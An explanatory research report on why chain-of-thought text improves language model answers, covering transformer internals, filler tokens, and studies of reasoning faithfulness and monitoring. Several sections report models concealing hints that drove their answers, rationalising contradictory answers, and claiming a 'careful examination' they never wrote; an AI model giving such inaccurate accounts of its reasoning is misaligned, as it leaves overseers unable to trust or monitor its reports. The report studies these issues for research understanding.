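# Why extra reasoning tokens improve a language model's answers: context, feature activation, error recovery and added computation

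## How generated text feeds back into a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer a question immediately, or it can first generate other text, such as working, notes or a plan. On many problems, especially in mathematics, its answers are more often correct when it generates this text first. Researchers call the text a chain of thought (CoT), and most leading models now write one whether or not the user asks.

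The obvious explanation is that the generated text holds intermediate results, as paper does for a person working with a pencil, and this may well be right. But some models also gain from a row of meaningless dots, and a chain of thought is not always faithful, meaning it does not always report what produced the answer. The competing explanations differ over what a model gets out of a word it has just written, which depends on a few facts about how these networks work.

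### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek V3, an open-weights model that *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines layer by layer, has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers, and it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 100-token answer therefore takes 100 forward passes, each through the same number of layers.

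Nearly all large models are Transformers, a design from 2017. For every token position a Transformer keeps one long vector of numbers, the residual stream. In DeepSeek V3 the vector has 7,168 entries. At the bottom of the stack it encodes only the token at that position, and each layer then adds something to it. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, put this in one line:

zₗ₊₁(t) = zₗ(t) + Fₗ(zₗ, t)

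Here zₗ(t) is the vector for token t after layer l, and Fₗ is the update that the next layer computes. DeepSeek V3 repeats this step about 60 times. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Part of each update comes from attention, the operation by which one token position reads information from earlier positions. It can't read from later ones, so in the phrase "tungsten plus carbon", the vector at "tungsten" can't reflect the word "carbon", though the vector at "carbon" can reflect "tungsten". Because new text doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions, the model doesn't need to recompute them. It stores the keys and values from each layer, the two kinds of vector that later positions look up, in the KV cache. Each new forward pass then processes only the newest token and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values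 from the cache.

### The token route and the cache route

An earlier position can affect a later one through two channels, described in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026).

In the cache route, attention in layer l+1 at a later position can use the states that earlier positions had after layer l. In the token route, the model converts the final layer's output vector into a set of probabilities, selects one token from them, and takes that token as input before layer 1 of the next forward pass.

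Information that passes between positions through the cache can only move to higher layers. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a useful fact first appears in the vector at layer 40. Later positions can read it only from layer 41 upward, which leaves them twenty layers to use it, however many positions are added. If the model writes the fact down, the next pass has it from the start and can use all 60 layers for whatever comes next. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes this restriction, noting that a layer can use only what lower layers have produced, even when the network has already worked out something better higher up. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning, concludes that the written text is the only path from later layers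 back to earlier ones.

This matters most for serial computation, where each step needs the result of the one before, and much less for parallel computation, where steps can run at the same time. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can travel through at most as many steps as there are layers in a single forward pass, and that only a token fed back as input adds more. A 60-layer model that writes 20 tokens can therefore perform up to 1,200 layer-steps in sequence, but only 60 if the tokens are uninformative. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a formal measure of the longest computation a model can do without writing any of it down.

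Feeding a token back into the model restarts processing at the first layer but loses much of the detail in the model's internal state. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. The cache can carry far more because it holds data from every layer at every position, so later positions can use partial results that no single word would express.

Language models can make errors because later layers cannot pass results back to earlier ones. For example, a model can fail a question that needs two lookups in a row because the first result appears in too late a layer for the second lookup to use it. In an experiment that Tirosh and colleagues cite, copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of such failures. They also ran a more controlled test, training tiny two-layer Transformers to track five objects through a series of shuffles.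 An ordinary network did no better than chance on 12 or more shuffles, even with eight times the normal training. A network of the same depth that fed its whole output distribution into the next position, instead of a single token, solved every length in its training range, up to 16 shuffles. The task is artificial and the networks are tiny, but the two designs differ in little besides the feedback.

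### One sum by three routes

One question Brauer and colleagues use is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6, so the answer is 80. The two lookups do not depend on each other, so a model can do them in parallel, but the addition needs both results.

If the model must answer immediately, it has to do all the work in a single pass through its layers. The positions in the question can start on the lookups, and attention can pass their results to the position where the answer forms, but both numbers must be available in early enough layers for later layers to add them. On 1,500 questions of this form, DeepSeek V3 was right 21.1% of the time and Kimi K2, an open-weights model from Moonshot AI, was right 27.3% of the time. The no-CoT baseline is a model's score when there is no text between the question and the answer.

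Those scores are low for a sum that is easy with a periodic table at hand, but newer models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested sums of two facts drawn from a wider pool that included ages at death. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 got 64.7% with a bare prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 86.7% with twenty worked examples before the question. Chained questions, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", were harder. They also involve two facts, but the second lookup cannot start until the first has finished. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of them right under similar conditions. The two sets of questions draw on different facts, so the gap only roughly measures how much accuracy drops when one lookup depends on the other.

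If the model writes "Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6" before it answers, it can use all its layers to look up each number in a separate pass. Both numbers are then in the input to the first layer, so every layer is available for adding them. Mistakes also become input, so if the model writes "47" for tungsten, later passes receive the wrong number.

In the dots-only prompts, the question is followed by filler and then the answer, and Brauer and colleagues put five solved examples in the same form first. The dots are filler tokens, which carry no information about the question. The token route therefore adds nothing useful, since the input at each filler position is always a dot. The cache route still works. One dot position can read the question and look up the 74, another can look up the 6, and the answer position can read both results. The model gains width, meaning more positions in which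 to do the lookups side by side, and perhaps a better chance that both numbers are ready before the last layers. It gains no depth, because a number found at layer 40 of a dot is still unavailable below layer 41. For the same reason, no dot's computation needs another dot's output, so software can process all the dots in a prompt in one parallel run.

Adding fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from a no-CoT baseline of 21.1% to 24.1%, an uplift of 3.0 percentage points. Adding fifty counting tokens ("1 2 3 …") raised Kimi K2's score from a no-CoT baseline of 27.3% to 35.6%, an uplift of 8.3 points. Filler placed before the question gave no uplift on these tasks, as expected, because tokens can attend only to earlier text and so the filler could not draw on the question.

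A written chain of thought uses both routes. The words "74" and "6" re-enter the model as input at the first layer, but their positions, and those of "is" and "and" around them, also have cached activations, just as a dot's position does. So we can't determine which route produced a gain from writing first by looking at the gain alone.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

The practice of having language models write out intermediate steps began with arithmetic and computer programs. Models that could write fluent prose in one pass had trouble adding long integers or working out what a program would do. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained Transformers to write the steps in a "scratchpad" before answering, which greatly improved results on tasks from long addition to running arbitrary programs.

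Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to write out their steps without training them to do so. They put eight examples with step-by-step solutions into the prompt, and the models imitated the format. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and were less accurate than without them. On single-step problems, the method barely helped even large models.

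*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the worked examples weren't necessary. The researchers began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", then prompted it for a final answer once it had written out its reasoning. A version of GPT-3 went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. The paper also gave early evidence that the measured gain can depend on how the prompt is worded. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without a chain of thought when the prompt ended with one phrase and 54.3% when it ended with another. Adding a chain of thought raised the score by 42 points with the first phrase and lowered it by two with the second.

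Since late 2024, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models, developers have explicitly trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Korbak and colleagues, this training rewards the final answer and leaves the chain largely unsupervised, so the chain can take whatever form helps the model answer. Users can often set how much reasoning they want. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, increasing the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 raises its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about two and a half times as many tokens.

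How much it still helps a model to write before answering depends heavily on the comparison. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to keep reasoning out of the "direct" condition. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in their study scored 2.7 points higher with chain of thought than when asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to. "Uplift" here refers to the 16.0-point gain.

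The kind of task matters at least as much. In a survey of the field, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, report large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, with small or even negative ones elsewhere. Newer comparisons of the same model with its thinking mode on and off mostly fit that:

- In competition mathematics the chain is close to indispensable for open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. He and colleagues erased it and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 points. These models had trained to answer with a chain in front of them, so the drop probably exaggerates what a model built to answer directly would lose.
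- *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which asks models to sort astronomical observations into five classes, finds gains of 7 to 12 points for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B.
- On recall of facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds a mean gain of only 2.3 points over 30 pairs, with a spread from −11.0 to +17.3. Some of the losses seem to come from models that decline to answer more often when they think.
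- On character-level tasks such as spotting palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) finds no gain for one model and a loss for another, though several of the tasks were nearly solved already and left little to gain.

Ariel and colleagues describe a problem that affects all of these comparisons except the erasure experiment. A model with thinking switched off may still reason in its visible answer, which would make the measured gain too small.

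Performance without a chain of thought is also improving fast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage with no chain of thought. The estimate agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes on mathematics. The same researchers had earlier expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

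### Four explanations and what they predict

Context: the earlier text gives later tokens more to work from, as the written 74 and 6 do for the sum.

The generated text activates features, which are directions in the model's internal activations that represent a property or behaviour. The relevant features here are associated with careful analysis.

Error recovery: a model that writes at length can revise a wrong first attempt before it commits to an answer.

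Added computation: each extra token brings further processing that later positions can read from the cache, whatever the token says.

All four explanations could be true together, in different proportions for different tasks. They predict different results when an experimenter changes the generated text. The experimenter can replace the text with dots, corrupt its content, or remove it and use steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only correct one.

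| Explanation | Dots replace the text | Someone corrupts the text | Steering replaces the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The gain disappears, because dots offer nothing to work from | The answer follows the error: 47 + 6 gives 53 | No gain, since a general direction does not supply the 74 |
| Feature activation | The gain disappears, unless dots happen to switch on the same features | The gain survives as long as the text still reads like careful analysis | Most of the gain returns |
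| Error recovery | The gain disappears, because there is no first attempt to revise | The model often repairs the error, provided it can go on writing | Little gain until the model can write again; a direction that promotes checking should then help |
| Added computation | The gain survives, at least for work that can run in parallel | The gain survives if the length stays the same | No gain, because steering adds no tokens |

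## Text that helps and text that explains

Suppose a model is asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and it writes "Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6" before answering. This chain of thought is useful if the model answers better after writing it. The answer depends on the text if a different text would have led to a different answer, for example if writing 47 for tungsten would have produced 53. The text is faithful if it describes the computation behind the answer, which here means that the model looked up the two numbers and added them instead of, say, recalling the sum from a similar question.

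People often infer faithfulness from usefulness. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The model answers more accurately when it writes the text.
2. So the model uses the text to reach its answer.
3. So the text shows how the model reached its answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the text being a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. By the paper's fairly mild standard, a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the decision, but it can leave out most of the internal detail.

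### From usefulness to dependence

An accuracy gain is an average, so it doesn't show which answers needed the text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model got 28% right without a chain of thought and 43% with one. Despite this large gain, up to two-thirds of the answers it got right with a chain of thought may not have needed it.

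To find out, they cut the text off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer immediately. They also had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model write the rest. In one problem, 24% of the people who own a television own at least four. When the sentence with the mistake gave this figure as 20%, the model carried the error through to an answer of 6%, found that this was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

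The table gives results for five of the eight tasks. The last two columns average over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Answers changed by truncation | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
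| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On LogiQA, the text often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed. On HellaSwag, it spoiled more than it fixed. Text can also help when its content has no bearing on the answer, as Kimi K2's gain from counting tokens shows. Whether text helps is therefore poor evidence of whether the answer depends on its content, and the step from line 1 to line 2 needs its own test for each task.

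Paraphrasing tested whether the model encodes helpful information in its choice of words. A second model, which wasn't given the question, reworded the opening of the chain, and the original model continued from there with almost no change in accuracy. Replacing the whole chain with dots gave this model no gain either, so where the chain helped on these tasks, the meaning of its text seems to have been responsible.

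The results of these tests are ambiguous. An unchanged answer can mean that the model didn't use the faulty step or that it corrected the mistake. A changed answer can mean that the missing sentence mattered or, as Barez and colleagues caution, just that half-finished chains are unusual input for the model. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no independent way to check how the model reached its answers. Their tests measure how much the answers depend on the written reasoning, but can't establish that any of the chains was faithful.

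### From dependence to disclosure

*CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to rely on their written reasoning, defines a chain of thought as faithful if the question influences the answer only through the text. A chain consisting only of "The answer is 80" would satisfy this definition but explain nothing, and the paper warns that forcing the text to determine the answer may produce such chains.

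A text can also lead to an answer without revealing what influenced it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with worked examples, reordering the options so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter on new questions too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. They justified whichever option the model had picked, even when it was wrong, as if the model had chosen it for its content.

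Those models are long out of date, but reasoning models have the same problem. Barez and colleagues also report that Chen and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer, such as "the answer is C", into the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of a model given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The written derivation went from a cosine of 0.8 to the answer 4, but internally the model had worked backwards from 4 to choose 0.8.

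The 25% and 39% rates depend partly on the hints used. Chua and Evans (2025) used their own hints and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, 7%. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models often acknowledged a correct bare answer less than 10% of the time, even though it raised their accuracy, but they acknowledged a correct hint written as an equation more than 80% of the time. Models can use an equation in their calculations, so it naturally appears in the working.

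*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) more directly separates whether a model depends on text in its reasoning from whether it discloses that dependence. The researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning, such as one about avoiding a particular answer, and this reliably changed the models' outputs. When asked about the change, the models rarely cited the inserted text. Qwen3-235B did so 17.9% of the time with extreme insertions. The models gave these explanations afterwards, and they may differ from the chain of thought, but the cause of the change is known.

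Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into hint tests. A chain of thought that omits a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be true. They took chains that failed to mention a decisive hint, from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and replaced each chain with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one about 60% did, so the text had been affecting the answers. They also found that a hint can influence an answer partly through text that never mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a slight bias builds up over many sentences even if none of them is plainly wrong.

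Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a small Gemma model mentioned it in at least one of 16 chains almost 90% of the time. Hints hidden in metadata went unmentioned no matter how many chains they sampled.

This is a fair correction to the claim that such text is only decorative. It gives less support to line 3 of the argument, because a user normally reads one chain, not 16. If that chain omits what changed the answer, the user will be wrong about what would change it back.

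### Rationalisation without planted hints

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that hint tests plant one known cue and look for one known behaviour, so they can't measure how common the problem is in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked ordinary factual questions in both directions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

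Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In the example that the paper prints, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest that the model was already leaning towards "no" and then produced an argument to fit.

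The researchers ran 4,834 such pairs on 15 leading models of the time. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that group of questions, and the errors matched that leaning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. An earlier version of the paper reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers filtered out more of the ambiguous questions.

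The paper notes that changing the wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, which could be an innocent explanation for many of the cases. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no switch of argument. Another 18% involved a switch of argument with the facts unchanged, which differences in recall can't explain. The overall rates of unfaithful pairs are low, especially for reasoning models, but the method only detects biases strong enough to make a model contradict itself.

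### Answers that form before the text states them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to estimate, at many points along a chain of thought, which option the model would finally choose. They used a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They also cut the chain short and forced the model to answer. Finally, they showed the text so far to a different language model, the monitor, which had to say which option the first model was settling on, or "N/A" if there was no sign yet.

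On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were already highly accurate when the reasoning began, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in its prediction of the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. In one of these chains, on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe put over 90% on option B from the start, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

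On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimates all started low and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the graduate ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weights model, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast. The GPT-OSS probe was also only about 51% accurate on the graduate questions, which makes the 0.227 hard to interpret.

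Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On the same exam questions, the accuracy of a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain of thought.

Much of the early text seems unnecessary for reaching the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the exam questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy. But the text may not be just for show. The monitor lags partly because it was instructed to treat a review of the options as neutral, so a model that checks every option before naming one would seem to disclose its answer late. Disclosing an answer late is also a less serious fault than explaining it falsely.

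Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation were about half as frequent in the chains where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step against 0.045). Such steps are evidence of real uncertainty somewhere in the chain, though the researchers found that they did not consistently come before or after the shift in the probe.

### Tasks that need the writing

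A model needs very little computation to recall a fact or choose the option that a prompt suggests, so it doesn't have to write out how it did so. Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks do require written text, because a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to go through it. The text then serves as working memory, and the answer must depend on it.

They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model may write out reasoning that it could have done silently, and further training or pressure to be brief could remove that propensity but not the necessity. Hint tests mostly measure propensity, so a poor result on them doesn't refute the argument from necessity.

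There is good evidence that models depend more on their written reasoning when tasks are harder. Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing out its reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of eight tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in chains that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers and made the model continue from there. It then answered wrongly 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 40.9% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. When the altered step was always a wrong number or operation, the rates were 3.9% on GSM8K and 64.5% on BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the pattern was weaker and less regular in the one with reasoning training.

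For hard tasks, the step from line 1 to line 2 is fairly safe, but line 3 doesn't fully follow. The argument shows that some of the information the model needs is in the text, but Korbak and colleagues say explicitly that other relevant reasoning may not be. They expect models trained on human writing to use words roughly as people do by default, but the argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text.

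People can also misjudge which tasks are hard enough to require a chain of thought. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on problems from the Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, tried a single example for n = 2, saw that it failed, and said that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for n ≥ 2. Its answer, n = 1, is correct. Proving this takes many steps, but the model could evidently guess it without them, and it presented the guess as the result of an examination that doesn't appear in its text. As models get better at working without a chain of thought, as the half-hour estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests they have, fewer tasks will require one.

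### Text, hidden states and computation

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, proposes that researchers treat three possible sources of the gain as rival hypotheses and design experiments to distinguish them. The gain could come from the meaning of the visible text, from the "latent-state trajectory" (the sequence of hidden states that carry the model's intermediate conclusions), or from generic serial computation.

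These three candidates correspond fairly well to three of the explanations in this report: context, feature activation and added computation. Error recovery doesn't match any single candidate, because revising a wrong attempt involves all three.

Wang argues for hidden states by elimination. The visible text is often unfaithful, and probes can often read the answer before the text gives it. This is evidence against the text being mainly responsible for the gain, because then changing its meaning should have the strongest effect on answers, and the model's internal commitment should follow the text closely. Steering a few particular features can also improve reasoning, which would be puzzling if computation alone were responsible, since any procedure that used as much compute should then bring most of the gain. Hidden states fit both sets of findings, so Wang concludes that they should be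 the default object of study, while allowing that some tasks will be exceptions.

The paper also reports experiments on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each hypothesis had its own family of methods: written reasoning for the text, steering and related interventions for hidden states, and repeated sampling or search for computation. Wang compared the best method from each family using matched amounts of compute. Hidden-state methods did best on a cleaned-up GSM8K, by 1.9 points. Written reasoning did best on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, by 2.3 points, and computation did best on competition mathematics, by 3.4 points. No family was clearly best on a programming benchmark. In a further test on GSM8K, preserving the relevant hidden states and corrupting the text did 4.9 points better than preserving the text and disrupting the hidden states.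 On HotpotQA, preserving the text did 1.9 points better.

These results are weak support for so general a title. The margins are small and come from a single test run in a single-author position paper. Wang also sorted the tasks into categories beforehand. Text was supposed to matter on HotpotQA, where the set-up made success depend on a written retrieval plan, so text was nearly guaranteed to win. Hidden states won in the category Wang calls "ordinary", whose natural example is a set of grade-school problems that these models solve 86% to 93% of the time. Jia and Mu found that Gemma rarely followed an altered step on this kind of task. The result may have more to do with easy questions than with reasoning in general.

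A deeper problem with treating text and hidden states as rivals is that a model can only use a written "74" by turning it into hidden states, so everything the text contributes shows up there as well. Hidden states are also closer to the output, so disrupting them would probably have large effects even if the text had supplied every fact they contain. To decide between the two, an experiment has to show where the information in the hidden states came from, which disrupting them doesn't do.

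## Context: earlier text as material for later tokens

According to the context explanation, writing out reasoning improves a model's answer because later tokens can use the earlier text. The text could serve as memory, storing a result that a later step uses. It could also work by conditioning, making the right answer more probable even if the model computes nothing with the words.

### Memory and conditioning

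When a model adds two atomic numbers, the text it has already written serves as memory. It writes "74" for tungsten and "6" for carbon, then reads both back to add them, so the answer depends on exactly which numbers it wrote.

Conditioning needs no arithmetic. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability that depends on all the text so far. If x is the question, z the chain of thought and y the answer, then

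P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

and writing helps when the right answer is more probable given both x and z than given x alone. Suppose the question is about the climate of France's capital. Once the model has written "Paris", the word "oceanic" becomes more likely, because the two often stand close together in its training text.

In this formal sense memory is just one kind of conditioning, but we can still use experiments to distinguish stored results from the effect of having relevant words in the context. If the text stores results, changing a number should change the answer to match, and deleting the words around the numbers should barely reduce accuracy. If relevant words help just by being there, a wrong number among them should do little harm, and adding more of them should help.

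### Changing a stored number

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested memory most directly in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned (trained further) a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on two tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones. The first was long multiplication, done digit by digit with carries. The second was finding the largest sum along a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down, so that the best total for each cell depends on the cells above it and to its left. The model was nearly perfect when trained to write the steps, but when trained to answer at once, it had trouble with three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers.

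They then took the model's working for four-digit by four-digit multiplications, replaced one number in it with a random one, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They counted a success only if the model gave the final answer that the false number implied. For example, changing a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7 gave 59471 instead of 59451. The model followed the false number in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%, and even more often on the grid task. A few of these successes are weaker evidence because the replaced number was the final result itself, which the model only had to copy.

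The largest group of failures, 1,291 cases, came from shortcuts. For example, in 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, but the model still gave the correct product for that line. It seems to have copied 7967 instead of assembling the digits it had just written. Most of the other failures were mistakes in adding or assembling partial results.

The words around the numbers hardly mattered. Zhu and colleagues removed "Calculate", "digit", "carry" and similar words from the training examples, which made the working almost unreadable. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose. They also replaced the digits of each step with a single vector that encoded the same values. Accuracy barely changed on multiplication, but fell by 9% on one size of grid.

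The model could leave out only so much of its working. When the researchers merged neighbouring grid cells, so that reaching the next stored value took up to three of the original steps, accuracy fell almost to zero for larger numbers, but not for those with one or two digits. Probes could read the next value from the model's activations only from about layer 20 onward, which is too late for the value to be of much use to later positions unless the model writes it down.

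These results all come from one small model trained on this exact format, in which each line follows from earlier ones. They show that a model can use text as memory and will learn to do so if training rewards it. For models without such training, the best comparison is probably with Jia and Mu's results for Gemma. They found that an altered step often misled the model on multi-step arithmetic, which it presumably couldn't redo without written steps, but rarely on grade-school problems.

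### Linking facts that rarely appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer a theory of when intermediate text should help with facts. Training text is local, in that a document usually covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia page on France names its capital and a page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages give the climate of "France's capital". A model therefore has good statistics for each link and poor ones for the jump. If A is the known fact, C the wanted one and B the link between them, then

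P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

provided that A says nothing more about C once B is known. By writing B, the model can use two probabilities that it has learned well in place of one that it hasn't.

They proved this for a simple case. Suppose a model sees only neighbouring pairs from a chain of variables, and something in its training pulls its estimates towards an even guess, which gives every value the same probability. Its direct estimate for two variables it has never seen together is the even guess. If it works through the variables in between, its estimate is on average λ × (the true probability) + (1 − λ) × (the even guess), for some λ between 0 and 1. This average is always closer to the true probability than the even guess is.

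In one experiment, researchers trained small Transformers from scratch on artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. Each training sample showed variables from one neighbourhood, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models gave much better estimates for these pairs when they first generated values for intermediate variables. Generating values for the same number of irrelevant variables didn't help, and longer traces were not noticeably more accurate than shorter ones. When nearly every variable appeared in each training sample, generating intermediate values made little difference.

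These results suggest that relevant content matters more than length, but they don't separate memory from conditioning well, because the model has to write a value for each link and a different value would lead to a different estimate. The theory helps explain why chain of thought adds so little on simple recall, where the model doesn't have to connect separate facts. The theory probably matters less for a large model, whose training text contains many more pairs of facts together.

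In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) give another reason why steps might help. They treat a question as a choice among N possible answers and argue that the error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of dimensions along which the model's representation of the text varies. Each written step narrows what can sensibly follow, so a chain of thought replaces this choice with n smaller ones of m options each, where mⁿ = N. The total error is then at most proportional to n × m^(2/d).

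With d = 6 and 8,000 possible answers, a direct choice gives an error of 20 in these units, and three choices among 20 options give about 8.1. Six choices among four or five options give about 9.9, so past some point extra steps increase the error. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), which is about 20 here, so a task with only 20 possible answers is best done in one step.

This argument compares upper bounds on the error, so real errors may not behave the same way, and it assumes that the choices form a tidy tree. In one check, Qwen3-32B was much less uncertain about each next token of a correct GSM8K solution than about the answer when it had to answer immediately. In this theory, earlier text helps by ruling out alternatives, so there is no reason to expect a benefit from words that rule out nothing.

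### Faulty worked examples

Researchers have often found that wrong content does little harm, which is surprising if content matters so much. They first found this by changing the worked examples used in a prompt to get a model to write out its steps.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, altered the worked examples given to a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. On GSM8K, the model solved 10.1% of problems when the examples gave only answers and 27.4% when they included steps. Replacing the numbers in the steps with Greek letters gave 25.7%. Putting in false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 gave 24.4%, which kept about five-sixths of the gain. Removing all the words and leaving only the equations lowered accuracy to 10.0%. They suggest that a model mainly learns from the examples what sort of thing to write, and learns little about how to solve the problem.

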